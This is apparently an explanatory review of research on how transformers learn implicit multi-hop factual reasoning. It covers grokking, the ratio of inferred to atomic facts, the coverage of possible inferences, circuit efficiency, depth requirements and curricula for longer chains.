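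Yuekun Yao, Du and colleagues (2025), in *Language models can learn implicit multi-hop reasoning*, used questions of this second form, such as "Who is the teacher of the instructor of Jennifer?", followed by "Answer:". They trained a network with the smallest GPT-2 design on four-hop questions, then analysed it. Linear probes could recover all four entities in the chain, including the answer, only from the last token of the prompt. Random guessing would have been right 1 per cent of the time.

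They also used a finer measure of causal effect than Wang and colleagues, who counted changed answers. They subtracted the probability of the correct answer after patching from its probability before, which captures a loss of confidence even if the answer stays the same. To test one hop at a time, they took each replacement state from a question in which only that hop's entity was different.

Replacing the first entity in the chain had its strongest effect in layer 1, and replacing the second had an effect mainly in layers 2 and 3. Replacing the third and fourth had effects in progressively higher layers. Patching tokens before the last one had no effect. The network therefore looked up the entities one after another, as in the symbolic experiments, but did so at a single position. Both kinds of network perform the steps in the same order, but the layer and position of the bridge depend on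 the task and its wording.

### How far the circuit evidence reaches

Wang et al., Ye et al. and Zhang et al. all located a bridge at layer 5, using eight-layer networks of the same width trained on random graphs of the same size. Their results show that the finding is reproducible in this setting, but not that the bridge would appear at the same depth in other networks. Ye et al. extended their clustering analysis to a larger model, but that model was also trained on a symbolic graph.

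Studies of pretrained language models offer some support for this circuit. A survey by Pan and colleagues describes work in which early layers identify the bridge entity and later layers use it to complete the inference. It also describes a study in which LLaMA-2 models reliably recalled the bridge but often failed to apply it to the second hop, which resembles the gap between readable and usable bridges. But pretrained models sometimes link the first entity directly to the answer without using the bridge, so a correct answer from one is weak evidence for the circuit.

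The best-known attempt to produce grokking with real facts has no comparable analysis. In *Grokking in the Wild*, Abramov, Steinbauer and Kasneci (2025) trained a network on an expanded version of 2WikiMultiHopQA, a set of multi-hop questions based on Wikipedia. They write that generalising circuits emerged, but their evidence is a set of accuracy curves. They acknowledge that how these circuits form "remains only partially understood" and leave logit-lens analysis of such tasks to future work.

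Experiments by He and colleagues show that accuracy curves alone are not enough to identify the two-step circuit. They trained networks with shared layers and added training questions that used the OOD facts as second hops. Test accuracy rose late, as in grokking, but the logit lens did not reveal the correct bridge entity in the middle layers. The researchers call this "fake grokking". The bridge may have been present in a form the lens could not read, but these networks also handled new facts differently. They memorised the facts without learning to combine them with old ones, whereas networks with a readable bridge could often use a new fact as the first hop straight away.

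## What ratio of inferred to atomic facts is needed

Wang and colleagues argue that a network changes to a generalising circuit because that circuit has to store fewer facts, an advantage that grows with φ. Better training accuracy can't drive the change, because a network that has memorised its training questions already gets them all right. Varma, Shah and colleagues (2023) had developed this argument for arithmetic in *Explaining grokking through circuit efficiency*.

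### Why training favours the cheaper circuit

With weight decay, training lowers a sum of two terms:

total loss = prediction loss + α × ½|θ|²,

where θ is the list of all the network's weights, |θ| is its length and α sets the strength of weight decay. The prediction loss keeps falling as the score for the right answer moves further ahead of the others, even when every answer is already right. This pushes the weights up, and the second term pushes them down. Varma and colleagues call a circuit efficient if it produces high scores from small weights. If two circuits both fit the training data, the network can lower its total loss by strengthening the more efficient one and weakening the other.

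The improvement comes late only if the efficient circuit is also slower to learn. Varma and colleagues showed this in a simulation with two fixed lookup tables, a general one that was correct on every question and another that was correct only on the training questions. Training could change only how much each table counted. The general table took over late if it was more efficient but slower to strengthen. If it was less efficient, it never took over, and if both tables strengthened equally fast, there was no delay.

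A memorising circuit has to store something extra for each new example, whereas a circuit that can add handles new sums without storing anything more. Varma and colleagues checked this with one-layer Transformers on addition modulo 113. As the number of examples grew, networks trained on random answers, which they could only memorise, needed larger weights to produce the same scores, while networks that had learnt to add did not. There should therefore be a critical dataset size at which the two circuits are equally efficient. As predicted, networks that could add lost the ability when they continued training on too small a part of the addition table. This happened at the same dataset size for every strength of weight decay.

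The theory is incomplete, because grokking can happen without weight decay. Varma and colleagues suspect that gradient descent itself has an effect similar to that of weight decay.

### Counting stored facts

Measuring how much of a network's weight belongs to one circuit is hard, so Wang and colleagues count the facts each circuit stores instead. Let A be the number of ID atomic facts and φ the ratio of inferred to atomic facts. The memorising circuit stores all the atomic facts and φA inferred facts, for a total of A(1 + φ). The generalising circuit stores the atomic facts in its lower layers and, in its upper layers, a second copy of those that appear as second hops, for a total of at most 2A.

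| φ | Memorising circuit | Generalising circuit | Memorising ÷ generalising |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 1.5A | at most 2A | at least 0.75 |
| 3.6 | 4.6A | at most 2A | at least 2.3 |
| 7.2 | 8.2A | at most 2A | at least 4.1 |
| 18 | 19A | at most 2A | at least 9.5 |

With the usual 38,000 ID facts and φ = 7.2, the memorising circuit stores 311,600 items and the generalising circuit at most 76,000.

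The two totals are equal at φ = 1, far below the ratios that experimenters use. A more careful count makes the mismatch worse. Each inferred fact has only one second hop, so φA inferred facts require at most φA copies in the upper layers. Below φ = 1, the generalising circuit therefore stores at most A(1 + φ) items, no more than the memorising circuit, so memorising never requires less storage at any ratio. Yet the question-answering data used by Abramov and colleagues produced no late improvement before they expanded it, when φ was about 0.5.

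The count is a rough proxy because it weights every stored item equally. It also leaves out the components that carry the representation of Michelle from one position to another, which Wang and colleagues assume are small by comparison. It predicts only which circuit is more efficient in the end, not how long the change takes.

In arithmetic, that time grows faster than exponentially as the training set shrinks. Varma and colleagues put the critical size well below the smallest dataset on which anyone had demonstrated grokking. They trained 200 networks near that size, on between 1,500 and 2,050 of the 12,769 possible sums. At least six finished with middling accuracy, and many others stayed at that level for millions of passes before they generalised fully. A two-hop network at φ = 2 might also generalise eventually, but too late for an ordinary experiment to detect.

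The same count applies to a single fact. Storing a second copy of (Michelle, born in, 1964) adds one item and replaces every stored answer that uses the fact as a second hop, which is about seven answers at φ = 7.2. A network can therefore switch from memorising to generalising circuits one fact at a time. Varma and colleagues' explanation of the sharp jump in arithmetic depends on there being no circuits in between. Two-hop questions allow mixtures of the two, which may be why accuracy on them rises gradually.

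### What a higher ratio does

On the graph with 2,000 entities, Wang and colleagues found that φ correlated strongly with the speed of generalisation. Every network fitted its training data within 25,000 steps. At φ = 18, Test-II accuracy reached 96.7 per cent before that point, so the network learnt to infer about as fast as it learnt to memorise and showed hardly any grokking. At φ = 7.2, Test-II accuracy took roughly 700,000 steps to become nearly perfect.

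Higher ratios also sped up generalisation on the comparison task, where Wang and colleagues tried 3.6, 7.2, 9 and 12.6. But accuracy on chains of two OOD facts (Test-OO) stayed at zero at every ratio, even φ = 18. This is expected from the storage argument, because extra questions about ID facts do not train the network to copy OOD facts into its upper layers.

The faster generalisation under stronger weight decay also fits this argument. According to Varma and colleagues' theory, weight decay should change how long the shift takes but not which circuit is more efficient. If so, stronger weight decay would speed up generalisation without lowering the minimum ratio. Wang and colleagues varied weight decay only at φ = 9, so their results can't show whether the minimum ratio stays the same.

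### Critical size or critical distribution

Earlier explanations of grokking centred on the amount of training data. Wang and colleagues tested this by holding φ at 9 and changing the number of entities, which changes the number of atomic and inferred facts in proportion. The gap between the training and Test-II curves, measured in passes through the data, stayed about the same. A larger graph still needs more steps because each pass is longer. They got the same result at other ratios and proposed that grokking depends on a critical data distribution rather than a critical data size.

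This follows from the same reasoning as Varma and colleagues' critical dataset size, though the two seem to conflict. In modular addition, the general method has the same amount to store however many sums the network trains on, so more data always makes memorising relatively worse. In a growing knowledge graph, the generalising circuit also has more to store, since it can't use a rule to work out whom a new person married. Doubling the number of facts of every kind doubles the amount that each method must store, so the ratio between the two amounts stays the same.

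If the graph stays the same and only the number of inferred facts grows, size and distribution change together, so a critical ratio is also a critical size for that graph. If the critical ratio were 4, for example, a graph with 38,000 ID facts would need 152,000 inferred facts. Wang and colleagues' result therefore contradicts the idea that a fixed number of examples is enough for any graph, but it doesn't contradict the efficiency argument.

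### The thresholds of 3.6 and 5.4

Later papers cite Wang and colleagues for a minimum ratio but disagree about its value. Abramov and colleagues give 3.6 as the minimum for slow grokking. Zhang and colleagues write that models grok on Test-II only when the ratio exceeds about 5.4.

Wang and colleagues do not state either threshold in their text. They report that φ correlates with the speed of generalisation, and that they consistently observed generalisation to unseen ID questions. The text gives ratios of 5.4, 7.2, 9, 12.6 and 18 for the composition task, and gives 3.6 only for the comparison task. Each supposed threshold therefore matches the lowest ratio given for one of the two tasks.

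The lowest ratio in a successful set of runs is only an upper bound on the minimum needed. If composition works at 5.4, the minimum is 5.4 or less. Finding it would require testing lower ratios until generalisation failed, and training those networks long enough to distinguish failure from delayed generalisation. Abramov and colleagues say their thresholds are approximate and depend on the architecture, but they still formally define a knowledge base as "generalizable" only if the ratio for each relation exceeds the minimum.

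Zhang and colleagues' choice of φ = 7.2 doesn't depend on the disputed number. They wanted a ratio high enough for Test-II and low enough to keep training manageable.

### How high the ratio can go

A graph yields only a limited number of two-hop facts. Each chain passes through a bridge entity, and any fact that leads to the bridge can combine with any fact that starts from it. If in(b) is the number of ID facts that end at entity b and out(b) is the number that start there, the highest possible ratio is

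φ_max = [sum over all b of in(b) × out(b)] ÷ A.

In the small graph from the introduction, two ID facts lead to Michelle and two start from her, which gives four chains. One fact leads to Chicago and one starts there, which gives a fifth. No other entity is a bridge, so φ_max is 5 ÷ 5 = 1. The training set had four of the five chains, and the other was the Test-II question.

Wang and colleagues' graph has about 722,000 ID–ID chains and 38,000 ID facts, so φ_max is about 19. Training at φ = 18 therefore covers about 95 per cent of all possible ID–ID questions, while training at φ = 7.2 covers 38 per cent.

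When Wang and colleagues raised φ, the ratio of inferred to atomic facts, they also raised coverage, the share of possible inferences that the network trains on. Either change could explain the fast generalisation at φ = 18. Their experiment with larger graphs doesn't separate the two, because each entity kept its 20 facts whatever the size of the graph. The maximum φ therefore stayed at 19, so φ = 9 always meant a coverage of 47 per cent.

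The comparison task shows that high coverage is not always necessary. It had 1,000 entities with 20 attributes each, and 90 per cent of these 20,000 facts were ID. Any two entities can be compared in either order, so the ID facts allowed about 16 million comparisons, which put the ceiling on φ at about 900. At φ = 7.2, the network trained on less than 1 per cent of these comparisons and still generalised. But comparing is a different task with a different circuit, and each attribute has only 20 possible values, so this result is weak evidence about the coverage that chaining needs.

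A direct test would keep φ at 7.2 and give each entity 40 facts instead of 20, which would lower coverage from 38 to 19 per cent. If the network generalised just as fast, the ratio would be a better explanation than coverage.

### Separating ratio from coverage

The closest thing to such a test is an experiment by Chang, Park and colleagues (2025), in *Characterizing Pattern Matching and Its Limits on Compositional Task Structures*, a paper formerly called *The Coverage Principle*. They used a two-step task with no atomic facts in training. The input is three tokens, x₁, x₂ and x₃. A random table f₁ turns the first two into a hidden intermediate value, and a second random table f₂ combines that value with x₃ to give the answer:

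answer = f₂(f₁(x₁, x₂), x₃).

In the Obama example, x₁ and x₂ would be "Barack" and "wife", the hidden value Michelle, and x₃ "born in".

As in Ye and colleagues' run without atomic facts, the network can treat "Barack, wife" and "Sasha, mother" as interchangeable if they give the same answers when followed by endings such as "birthplace". Chang and colleagues use k for the number of shared endings that support such a match. A question is within k-coverage if a series of substitutions, each supported by at least k shared endings, connects it to a training question.

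With 50 tokens and 5,000 training examples, every ID test question was already within coverage at k = 1, but one shared ending was not enough in practice. Chang and colleagues trained a network with the same eight-layer design on 10,000 examples and sorted the test questions by the highest k at which they were covered. The network learned to answer questions with more support much sooner, and those with little support lagged even after very long training. Accuracy on questions outside coverage stayed at chance. So two questions about the same graph, at the same φ, can differ greatly in how easily a network learns to answer them.

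Chang and colleagues also measured how much data the network needed as the number of tokens, n, increased. Their criterion was 99 per cent accuracy on unseen ID questions within 100 passes of reaching that level on the training data. The requirement grew as n^2.26. The number of single facts grows as n² and the number of possible questions as n³, so this separates the two explanations:

- The required ratio grows as n^2.26 ÷ n² = n^0.26. Doubling n raises it by about 20 per cent.
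- The required coverage changes as n^2.26 ÷ n³ = n^−0.74. Doubling n lowers it by about 40 per cent.

The ratio of inferred to atomic facts needed for generalisation varies, but much less than the needed share of all possible inferences. A network trained on a dense graph can generalise from a small share of the possible inferences, as long as each fact appears in enough of them.

Chang and colleagues also proved that a learner that needs k shared endings requires about n^(2.5 − 0.5/k) examples, apart from logarithmic factors. A rough calculation shows where this comes from. Suppose each opening pair appears with m of the n possible endings. Two pairs with the same hidden value then share about m²/n endings, and the chance that they share k of them is roughly (m²/n)^k. About n pairs lead to each hidden value, so a typical pair has at least one supported match when

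n × (m²/n)^k ≥ 1, or m ≥ n^(0.5 − 0.5/k).

Multiplying m by the n² pairs gives the exponent in the theorem. For k = 2 it is 2.25, almost exactly the measured value.

The same reasoning suggests why speed depends so strongly on φ in Wang and colleagues' graph. "Barack's wife" can combine with about 19 ID facts about Michelle, and training includes a fraction φ/19 of the resulting questions. The fraction is the same for "Sasha's mother", so the number of these facts that training combines with both phrases is about 19 × (φ/19)² = φ²/19.

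| φ | Share of possible questions in training | Average shared endings |
|---|---|---|
| 3.6 | 19% | 0.7 |
| 5.4 | 28% | 1.5 |
| 7.2 | 38% | 2.7 |
| 9 | 47% | 4.3 |
| 12.6 | 66% | 8.4 |
| 18 | 95% | 17.1 |

Doubling the ratio quadruples this evidence. At a ratio of 3.6, most pairs of descriptions share one ending or none, though the two descriptions in a pair could still be matched through a third. We can't derive a threshold from these figures, because Wang and colleagues' networks also trained on the atomic facts, which directly link "Barack, wife" and "Sasha, mother" to the same name.

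### How sharp the threshold is

With 50 tokens, Chang and colleagues found a sharp transition. Their network went from failing unseen ID questions to answering them all correctly when the training set reached around 20,000 of the roughly 61,000 possible examples. At that size, each seen opening pair appeared in about 11 examples, as a first-hop fact would at φ = 11 in Wang and colleagues' graph. Wang and colleagues' network also succeeded at a lower ratio, 7.2, but it trained for more than 1,100 passes. Chang and colleagues measured their transition after 100 extra passes, and longer training could move it.

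A graph with a more realistic structure produced no such jump. In *A Taxonomy of Transcendence*, Abreu, Zhang and colleagues (2025) took the structure of a graph based on Wikidata, gave its entities fictional names and divided its facts into 5,000 clusters. They then trained a pretrained 1-billion-parameter Llama 3.2 model on paragraphs about single entities and on two-hop facts whose hops came from the same cluster. The test questions combined facts from different clusters.

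Accuracy on these questions rose linearly with the number of two-hop facts in training. With all 80,000, it reached 34 per cent, compared with 20 per cent for guesses based on simple statistics. Varying the wording of the single facts raised it to 37 per cent, but varying the wording of the two-hop facts made no difference. Abreu and colleagues could not add more two-hop facts because they had used all those available within clusters, a ceiling of the kind calculated above.

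The model made only ten passes through the data, with each two-hop fact repeated 20 times per pass, so a later rise is possible. The straight line may also reflect the uneven structure of real graphs. In a random table, most facts get similar amounts of support and become usable at about the same point. In a realistic graph, some facts appear in many chains and others in few, so they would become usable at different times and the average would climb steadily.

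### Ratios for single relations

An average over the whole graph can hide relations that rarely appear in chains. Abramov and colleagues therefore calculate a separate ratio for each relation r:

φ_r = (inferred facts that involve r) ÷ (atomic facts that involve r).

In the small graph, the overall φ is 0.8, but the ratio differs between relations. It is 3 for "birthplace", which occurs in one ID fact and three training questions, and 1 for "wife", which occurs in one ID fact and one training question.

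These ratios are on a different scale from φ, because a two-hop fact normally involves two relations and counts towards both. In the small graph, the five relations have ratios of 1, 2, 1, 3 and 1, which average 1.6, twice the overall ratio. Abramov and colleagues nevertheless compare φ_r with 3.6, a value they took from experiments on the overall ratio. Counted per relation, those experiments would have had an average φ_r of about 7.2.

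The per-relation ratio also doesn't show whether facts appear as first or second hops. "Wife" appears in the small training set only as a first hop, so training on that set would not lead a network to store facts about wives in its upper layers, however many such questions it included. Position also mattered in the fake grokking that He and colleagues found, where the extra questions used OOD facts only as second hops. When they added questions with these facts in both positions, the networks answered through a readable bridge entity within 300,000 steps. For a practical dataset, counting how often each fact appears in each position would be more informative than calculating one ratio per relation.

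### The branching-factor bound and hubs

Abramov and colleagues also estimate how high the ratio can go in a graph with a given branching factor b, the average number of atomic facts per entity. They assume that every possible arrow between two of the V entities exists with the same probability, b/(V − 1), independently of the others. A chain of n hops needs n + 1 different entities in order and n arrows between them, so the expected number of chains is

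V(V − 1)…(V − n) × (b/(V − 1))ⁿ,

which is close to V × bⁿ in a large graph. Dividing by the V × b atomic facts gives bⁿ⁻¹. For two hops, this is simply b. A graph with two facts per entity could then never exceed φ = 2, and the only remedy would be to add facts.

The result matches Wang and colleagues' graph, where b and the ceiling are both 19 for ID facts. But it is an average over random graphs, not a limit on any particular one. Abramov and colleagues' own simulation of three-hop chains gave higher ratios than the formula, and they acknowledge that the formula underestimates the true value.

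In real graphs the error can be much larger. The exact ceiling for two hops is

φ_max = b + cov(in, out) ÷ b,

where cov(in, out) is the covariance between the number of facts that lead to an entity and the number that start from it. It is positive if the entities with many incoming facts also tend to have many outgoing ones. In a random graph it is close to zero, which leaves b. Hubs, such as a country that thousands of facts mention and that has many recorded facts of its own, make it positive.

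Suppose 100 facts lead to one hub and another 100 start from it. The graph has 201 entities and 200 facts, so b is just under 1. It also has 100 × 100 = 10,000 chains, so φ_max is 50. Zhang and colleagues' Wikidata subgraph has about 1.08 facts per entity, but it gave a ratio of 9.6 even after they removed unsuitable chains. A sparse graph can therefore supply enough inferred facts without invented ones if its facts are concentrated around hubs.

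However, a ratio that comes from hubs is a poor guide to the rest of the graph. Adding 400 separate two-fact chains to the example, such as a person's birthplace and the state it lies in, gives a graph of 1,000 facts and 10,400 chains. Its φ_max is 10.4, higher than the ratio in most of Wang and colleagues' runs. But 800 of the facts are each in only one chain, and a network could learn the conclusions of those 400 chains only by memorising them or by applying what it had learnt from the hub.

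## What longer chains and larger models require

Every extra hop multiplies the number of possible questions. Suppose each person in a graph has 20 facts, such as a teacher and a boss, and each fact leads to another person, so the branching factor is 20. With 100 starting people, there are 100 × 20² = 40,000 two-hop questions, 100 × 20³ = 800,000 three-hop questions and 100 × 20⁴ = 16 million four-hop questions. Each extra hop therefore requires 20 times as much storage in a network that stores every answer separately, but at most one more copy of the facts in a network that chains them.

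### Data for three and four hops

Yao and colleagues measured how many of these questions a network needs in its training data. Their larger graph, like the example above, has 500 people in five groups of 100, and each person's 20 relations lead to people in the next group. All questions start in the first group, so the first hop always uses a fact about someone in the first group, the second hop uses a fact about someone in the second, and so on.

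They trained a network with the smallest GPT-2 design (12 layers) on all the single facts and a random sample of questions, then tested it on 3,000 unseen questions. They counted a task as learnt if accuracy passed 80 per cent.

| Hops | Possible questions | Smallest training sample that worked | Share of possible questions | φ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 40,000 | 20,000 | 50% | 5 |
| 3 | 800,000 | 200,000 | 25% | 33 |
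| 4 | 16,000,000 | 2,000,000 | 12.5% | 250 |

The last column divides the number of questions in each sample by the number of single facts they draw on, which is 4,000, 6,000 or 8,000. A ratio that is ample for two hops is far too low for four, even though four hops require a smaller share of the possible questions. The network's accuracy on four-hop questions jumped from 6.3 per cent with a sample of one million to 100 per cent with two million.

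A smaller graph, with 250 people and 10 relations, needed 4,000 questions for two hops, 20,000 for three and 80,000 for four. Yao and colleagues conclude that the data requirement grows exponentially with the number of hops. The figures fit this, but they cover only three chain lengths, and Yao and colleagues tried no two-hop sample smaller than 20,000 on the larger graph. Training lasted only 20,000 steps, or 40,000 for four hops on the larger graph. Some of the samples that failed might have worked with longer training, since grokking can take hundreds of thousands of steps.

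To find out why longer chains need so much data, they allowed only one relation in each of the first two hops of a four-hop question. The network then needed only 20,000 questions. They conclude that the number of relation combinations matters more than the number of facts in the chain. But if every question begins with "the boss of the teacher of", for example, the network can learn those two hops as a single lookup, so the task may not require four separate lookups. It also has the same number of possible questions as the two-hop task, 40,000.

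Chang and colleagues also found that longer chains need more data. With n tokens, the number of examples needed grew as n^2.58 for three hops and n^2.26 for two, so doubling n multiplies the number of examples by about 6 for three hops and 4.8 for two. These exponents stayed the same when they enlarged the network from 68 million to 1.5 billion parameters. When they trained networks to write out the intermediate values, the three-hop exponent fell to 1.76, close to that for two hops.

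Yao and colleagues found that larger networks did not need less data. On the smaller graph, GPT-2 models with up to 770 million parameters succeeded at the same sample sizes as the smallest one. Starting from a pretrained GPT-2 did not help, and on the smaller graph it increased the amount of data needed, perhaps because the researchers had not tuned the pretrained model's training settings.

### Layers for longer chains

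Yao and colleagues also trained shallower networks on the smaller graph, with samples that were large enough for 12 layers. The table gives their accuracy in per cent:

| Hops | 2 layers | 3 layers | 4 layers | 5 layers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 31 | 96 | 97 | 100 |
| 3 | 13 | 55 | 100 | 100 |
| 4 | 25 | 38 | 83 | 95 |

The model needed three layers to exceed 90 per cent accuracy on two-hop questions, four layers for three hops and five for four hops. This would be expected if the network looks up one entity after another, as the patching experiments indicate, and each lookup takes about one layer.

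They support the trend with a proof about questions such as "Who is the teacher of the boss of Jennifer? Answer:". The relations come before the name, so their hidden states can't depend on Jennifer. The proof compares how much information about the relations can reach the end of the prompt with how much the answer requires:

1. Only four tokens, from the name onwards, can combine the relations with Jennifer. If the network has L layers with H attention heads each, and each state has d numbers of p bits, these tokens can receive at most 4LHdp bits about the relations.
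2. For a suitably chosen set of relations, chains of k hops define at least (3/2)ᵏ different mappings from people to people. Identifying the right one takes more than k/2 bits.
3. Therefore 4LHdp must be at least k/2, which gives L ≥ k ÷ (8pdH).

The proof assumes that the name does not affect which positions receive attention. Yao and colleagues consider this reasonable but could not show that the result holds without it.

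The bound is also extremely weak for networks of this size. With 768 numbers per state, 12 heads and 16 bits per number, 8pdH is about 1.18 million, so the formula requires a second layer only for chains of more than 1.18 million hops. The bound shows that depth must eventually grow in proportion to chain length if the width stays fixed, but it can't explain the experimental finding that four hops took five layers.

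*Geometric Factual Recall in Transformers* (Ravfogel, Yehudai and colleagues, 2026) describes two ways to build a network that answers k-hop questions in one pass with k layers. One gives every layer its own lookup table of all the facts, so four hops take four copies. The other puts the answers to all possible chains from an entity into that entity's input vector, so the vector's length grows exponentially with the number of hops. The paper also proves that a network answering in one pass cannot keep both its vectors and its other weights small. This is a lower bound on storage and does not prove that k hops require k layers. A network that writes out the intermediate steps can answer with one layer and much shorter vectors.

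In principle, a network can use fewer layers. *Learning Compositional Functions with Transformers from Easy-to-Hard Data* (2025) describes a network for a related task, chaining permutations, in which each layer doubles the length of the combined chains. Eight hops then take about four layers. Linear depth therefore comes from looking up one entity at a time, as Yao and colleagues' networks learnt to do. Looped Transformers also avoid adding layers, and Kohli and colleagues tested whether they can handle longer chains than those in training.

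### Starting with shorter chains

A curriculum presents easier examples before harder ones. Yao and colleagues first trained on two-hop questions, then added three-hop and finally four-hop questions. On the larger graph, this reduced the number of three-hop questions needed from 200,000 to 40,000, and four-hop questions from 2 million to 100,000.

These figures overstate the saving because they leave out the shorter questions. The four-hop curriculum also used 32,000 two-hop and 100,000 three-hop questions, which brings the total to 232,000, about a ninth of the original 2 million. The three-hop total was 72,000, a little over a third of the original.

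The order of the questions mattered. Mixing all the lengths from the start helped on the smaller graph, but on the larger one the network still needed 2 million four-hop questions. Patching at successive checkpoints suggests why. Without a curriculum, the layers that handle the first three entities of a four-hop chain began to work together at around step 17,000, whereas with one, the network learnt the first lookup before it had to learn the next.

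*Learning Compositional Functions with Transformers from Easy-to-Hard Data* gives theoretical support for this. It shows that a broad class of learners, those that use only averages over their data and a feasible amount of computation, need exponentially more examples as chains get longer if they see only final answers. With a curriculum that doubles the chain length at each stage, a Transformer can learn the task with only polynomial growth in the number of examples. Yao and colleagues' curriculum added one hop at a time, and the data requirement still rose with each hop.

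### The smallest sufficient network

In *Finding the Minimal Parameter Budget for Implicit Reasoning*, Xinyi Wang, Tan and colleagues (2026) looked for the smallest network that infers missing facts as well as any larger one. Unlike two-hop questions, their prompts do not mention the steps. If A is the father of B and B is the father of C, the network has to complete "A, grandfather of" with C, so it must learn from other examples which chain of relations "grandfather of" stands for. They trained the networks only on triples, some of which followed from others, and tested them on 1,000 unseen triples with ten possible answers each.

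The optimal size is the smallest network whose lowest test loss during training comes within a small margin of the best at any size. Larger networks could match that loss, but many overfitted when training continued, so test loss first fell and then rose with size.

They then related the optimal size to a measure of the graph's complexity, called graph search entropy:

H(G) = Nₑ × (log₂ λ + Hʳ).

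Nₑ is the number of entities. λ is the largest eigenvalue of the graph's adjacency matrix, the table of which entities have arrows to which others. For long chains, λ is the factor by which the number of chains grows with each extra hop. Hʳ is the average uncertainty, in bits, about which relation comes next on the random walk whose path is hardest to predict.

Boshi Wang and colleagues' graph has 2,000 entities with 20 facts each, so λ is about 20. Twenty equally likely relations give Hʳ = log₂ 20, or about 4.3 bits. The graph search entropy is therefore about 2,000 × (log₂ λ + Hʳ), or 17,300 bits.

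Xinyi Wang and colleagues fitted a straight line to the optimal model sizes for their synthetic graphs and found that each extra bit of entropy required about 124 more parameters, or about 0.008 bits per parameter. The line explained 85 per cent of the variation in optimal size.

Xinyi Wang and colleagues fitted the line using only synthetic graphs, which they generated from random rules of two to four hops, with a few highly connected entities, as in real graphs. They tested one real graph, FB15K-237, a part of the Freebase knowledge base with 14,505 entities and 310,116 triples. The optimal model size for this graph was close to the line's prediction. This is encouraging, but it is a single check, and both kinds of graph used random numbers in place of names. When they turned the Freebase triples into English sentences, the relation between model size and performance was noisier. They say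 their results do not apply directly to language models trained on ordinary text.

They also prove that optimal size should grow in proportion to entropy, but the proof assumes that the network can represent each entity with a number of coefficients roughly proportional to its entropy. The experiments are therefore the main evidence for the law.

The figure of 0.008 bits per parameter is not directly comparable with estimates of how much a network can memorise, because it counts graph search entropy rather than the bits needed to store the facts. Johnston, Sanz and Belrose (2025), in *Examining Two Hop Reasoning Through Information Content Scaling*, measured about 1.6 bits per parameter for single facts, close to an earlier estimate of 2. Storing the 40,000 facts in Boshi Wang's graph takes about 11 bits per fact, or 440,000 bits, which is 25 times the graph search entropy. At 2 bits per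 parameter, storing them would take 220,000 parameters, while the fitted line suggests about 2.1 million for inference. On this graph, inference therefore needs about 10 times as many parameters as storage, not the 250 times implied by dividing 2 by 0.008.

### When a larger network groks

*How Large Must a Model Be to Grok?* (Song and Ye, 2026) covers modular arithmetic, mainly division, and does not test factual inference. Song and Ye trained two-layer Transformers of different widths on half of each division table.

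They explain grokking by comparing two times:

- **Memorising time** is the number of passes a network needs to fit random answers with the same information content as the division examples.
- **Generalising time** is the number of passes it needs to reach 99 per cent accuracy on unseen divisions.

Larger networks took less time both to memorise and to generalise, but memorising time fell faster at first. The smallest networks learnt neither the training examples nor the rule. Somewhat larger ones generalised without delay, even when they had room to memorise all the answers. Beyond a certain size, networks memorised faster than they generalised, and they began to grok.

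Across ten division tables, the two times crossed at a size that closely tracked the size at which all ten repeated runs showed a delay, but was typically about 48 per cent too high. Song and Ye also predicted that no network would grok consistently on tables for primes above about 168. They found five exceptions at 173, 181 and 191, but none at 193, 197 or 199. Their tests of different depths were inconclusive. Each new task or training setup needs its own calibration.

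### Why the findings on size differ

Boshi Wang and colleagues compared their eight-layer network with larger ones at φ = 5.4, 9 and 18. The larger networks converged in fewer steps but otherwise behaved the same. Each step takes more computation in a larger network, so fewer steps don't necessarily mean less computation overall.

This result is compatible with a minimum size because their smallest network was already large for its data. Its layers contain about 57 million weights, which could store roughly 113 million bits at 2 bits per parameter, while memorising all 313,600 training facts would take only about 3.4 million bits. The network also had eight layers for a task that Yao and colleagues' networks could learn with three, so it was unlikely to be short of space or depth. On Song and Ye's account, a network with so much spare capacity should also memorise quickly, so the delay is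 unsurprising.

Xinyi Wang and colleagues found that large networks could do worse, but they trained without weight decay, and weight decay favours the generalising circuit in Boshi Wang's experiments. Most of their runs on synthetic graphs also stopped after 10,000 steps, or about 100 passes through the largest graphs, compared with more than 1,100 passes for the two-hop network at φ = 7.2, so they may have missed an improvement that would have appeared with longer training.

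Johnston and colleagues' experiments are closer to Boshi Wang's task, but their networks had only 250,000 to 15 million parameters. They trained these networks on two-hop questions about up to 250,000 fictional people, and the amount the networks learnt was consistent with storing each fact twice. The gap between training loss and loss on unseen questions usually grew with network size. Johnston and colleagues suggest that networks near their capacity limit may use part of their extra space for memorised answers. The largest network trained on 1,000 people had almost no loss on either training or unseen questions, which is closer to Boshi Wang's result.

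Some of the small networks never generalised, even though they had enough capacity to store the single facts and combine them. Trained with four relations per person instead of 17, and ten two-hop questions for every single-fact question, they filled their capacity with memorised two-hop answers. To learn the single facts, they would first have had to forget some of those answers, which would have raised their loss.

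This is the opposite of what Song and Ye's small networks did, perhaps because the tasks differ. Division follows a compact rule, but even a network that generalises needs enough capacity to store all the facts in a graph. Training much smaller networks on Boshi Wang's graph would show whether the delay before generalisation disappears, as it does in arithmetic, or whether the networks memorise without ever generalising.

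## Why chaining fails on isolated facts and comparing does not

A standard Transformer trained on the usual random graph eventually answers Test-II and Test-OI questions, but never Test-IO or Test-OO. It can work out Malia's mother's birth year, but it can't name Barack's wife's brother. The second hop fails whenever it uses a fact that appeared in training only on its own.

Longer chains follow the same pattern. Ye and colleagues trained a network on three-hop questions over a graph with 1,000 entities, where 20 per cent of the facts were OOD. Of the eight possible combinations of ID and OOD facts, accuracy rose clearly on only two, chains made entirely of ID facts and chains whose only OOD fact came first. The failure also occurs in prose. In *Multi-Hop Knowledge Composition is Bound by Pretraining Exposure*, models could name a person's friend and that friend's birthday but almost never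 combined the two facts for people left out of the two-hop training questions.

### The missing second copy

Wang and colleagues attribute the failure to where the network stores its facts. For "Barack, wife, brother", layers 6 to 8 can find Michelle's brother only if they have their own copy of (Michelle, brother, Craig).

Training creates such a copy for (Michelle, born in, 1964) because that fact is the second hop of a training question about the birth year of Sasha's mother. No training question uses (Michelle, brother, Craig) as a second hop. The lower layers already produce the correct answer for "Michelle, brother", so a second copy would make the weights larger without improving any prediction. Weight decay therefore discourages a second copy, so more training on the same data doesn't help.

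The network still identifies Michelle in these questions, as Wang and colleagues found with the logit lens. On OOD questions, just as on ID questions, the layer-5 state at the first relation decoded to the bridge entity, and the state at the last position decoded to the second relation. The upper layers therefore have both inputs for the lookup but can't complete it.

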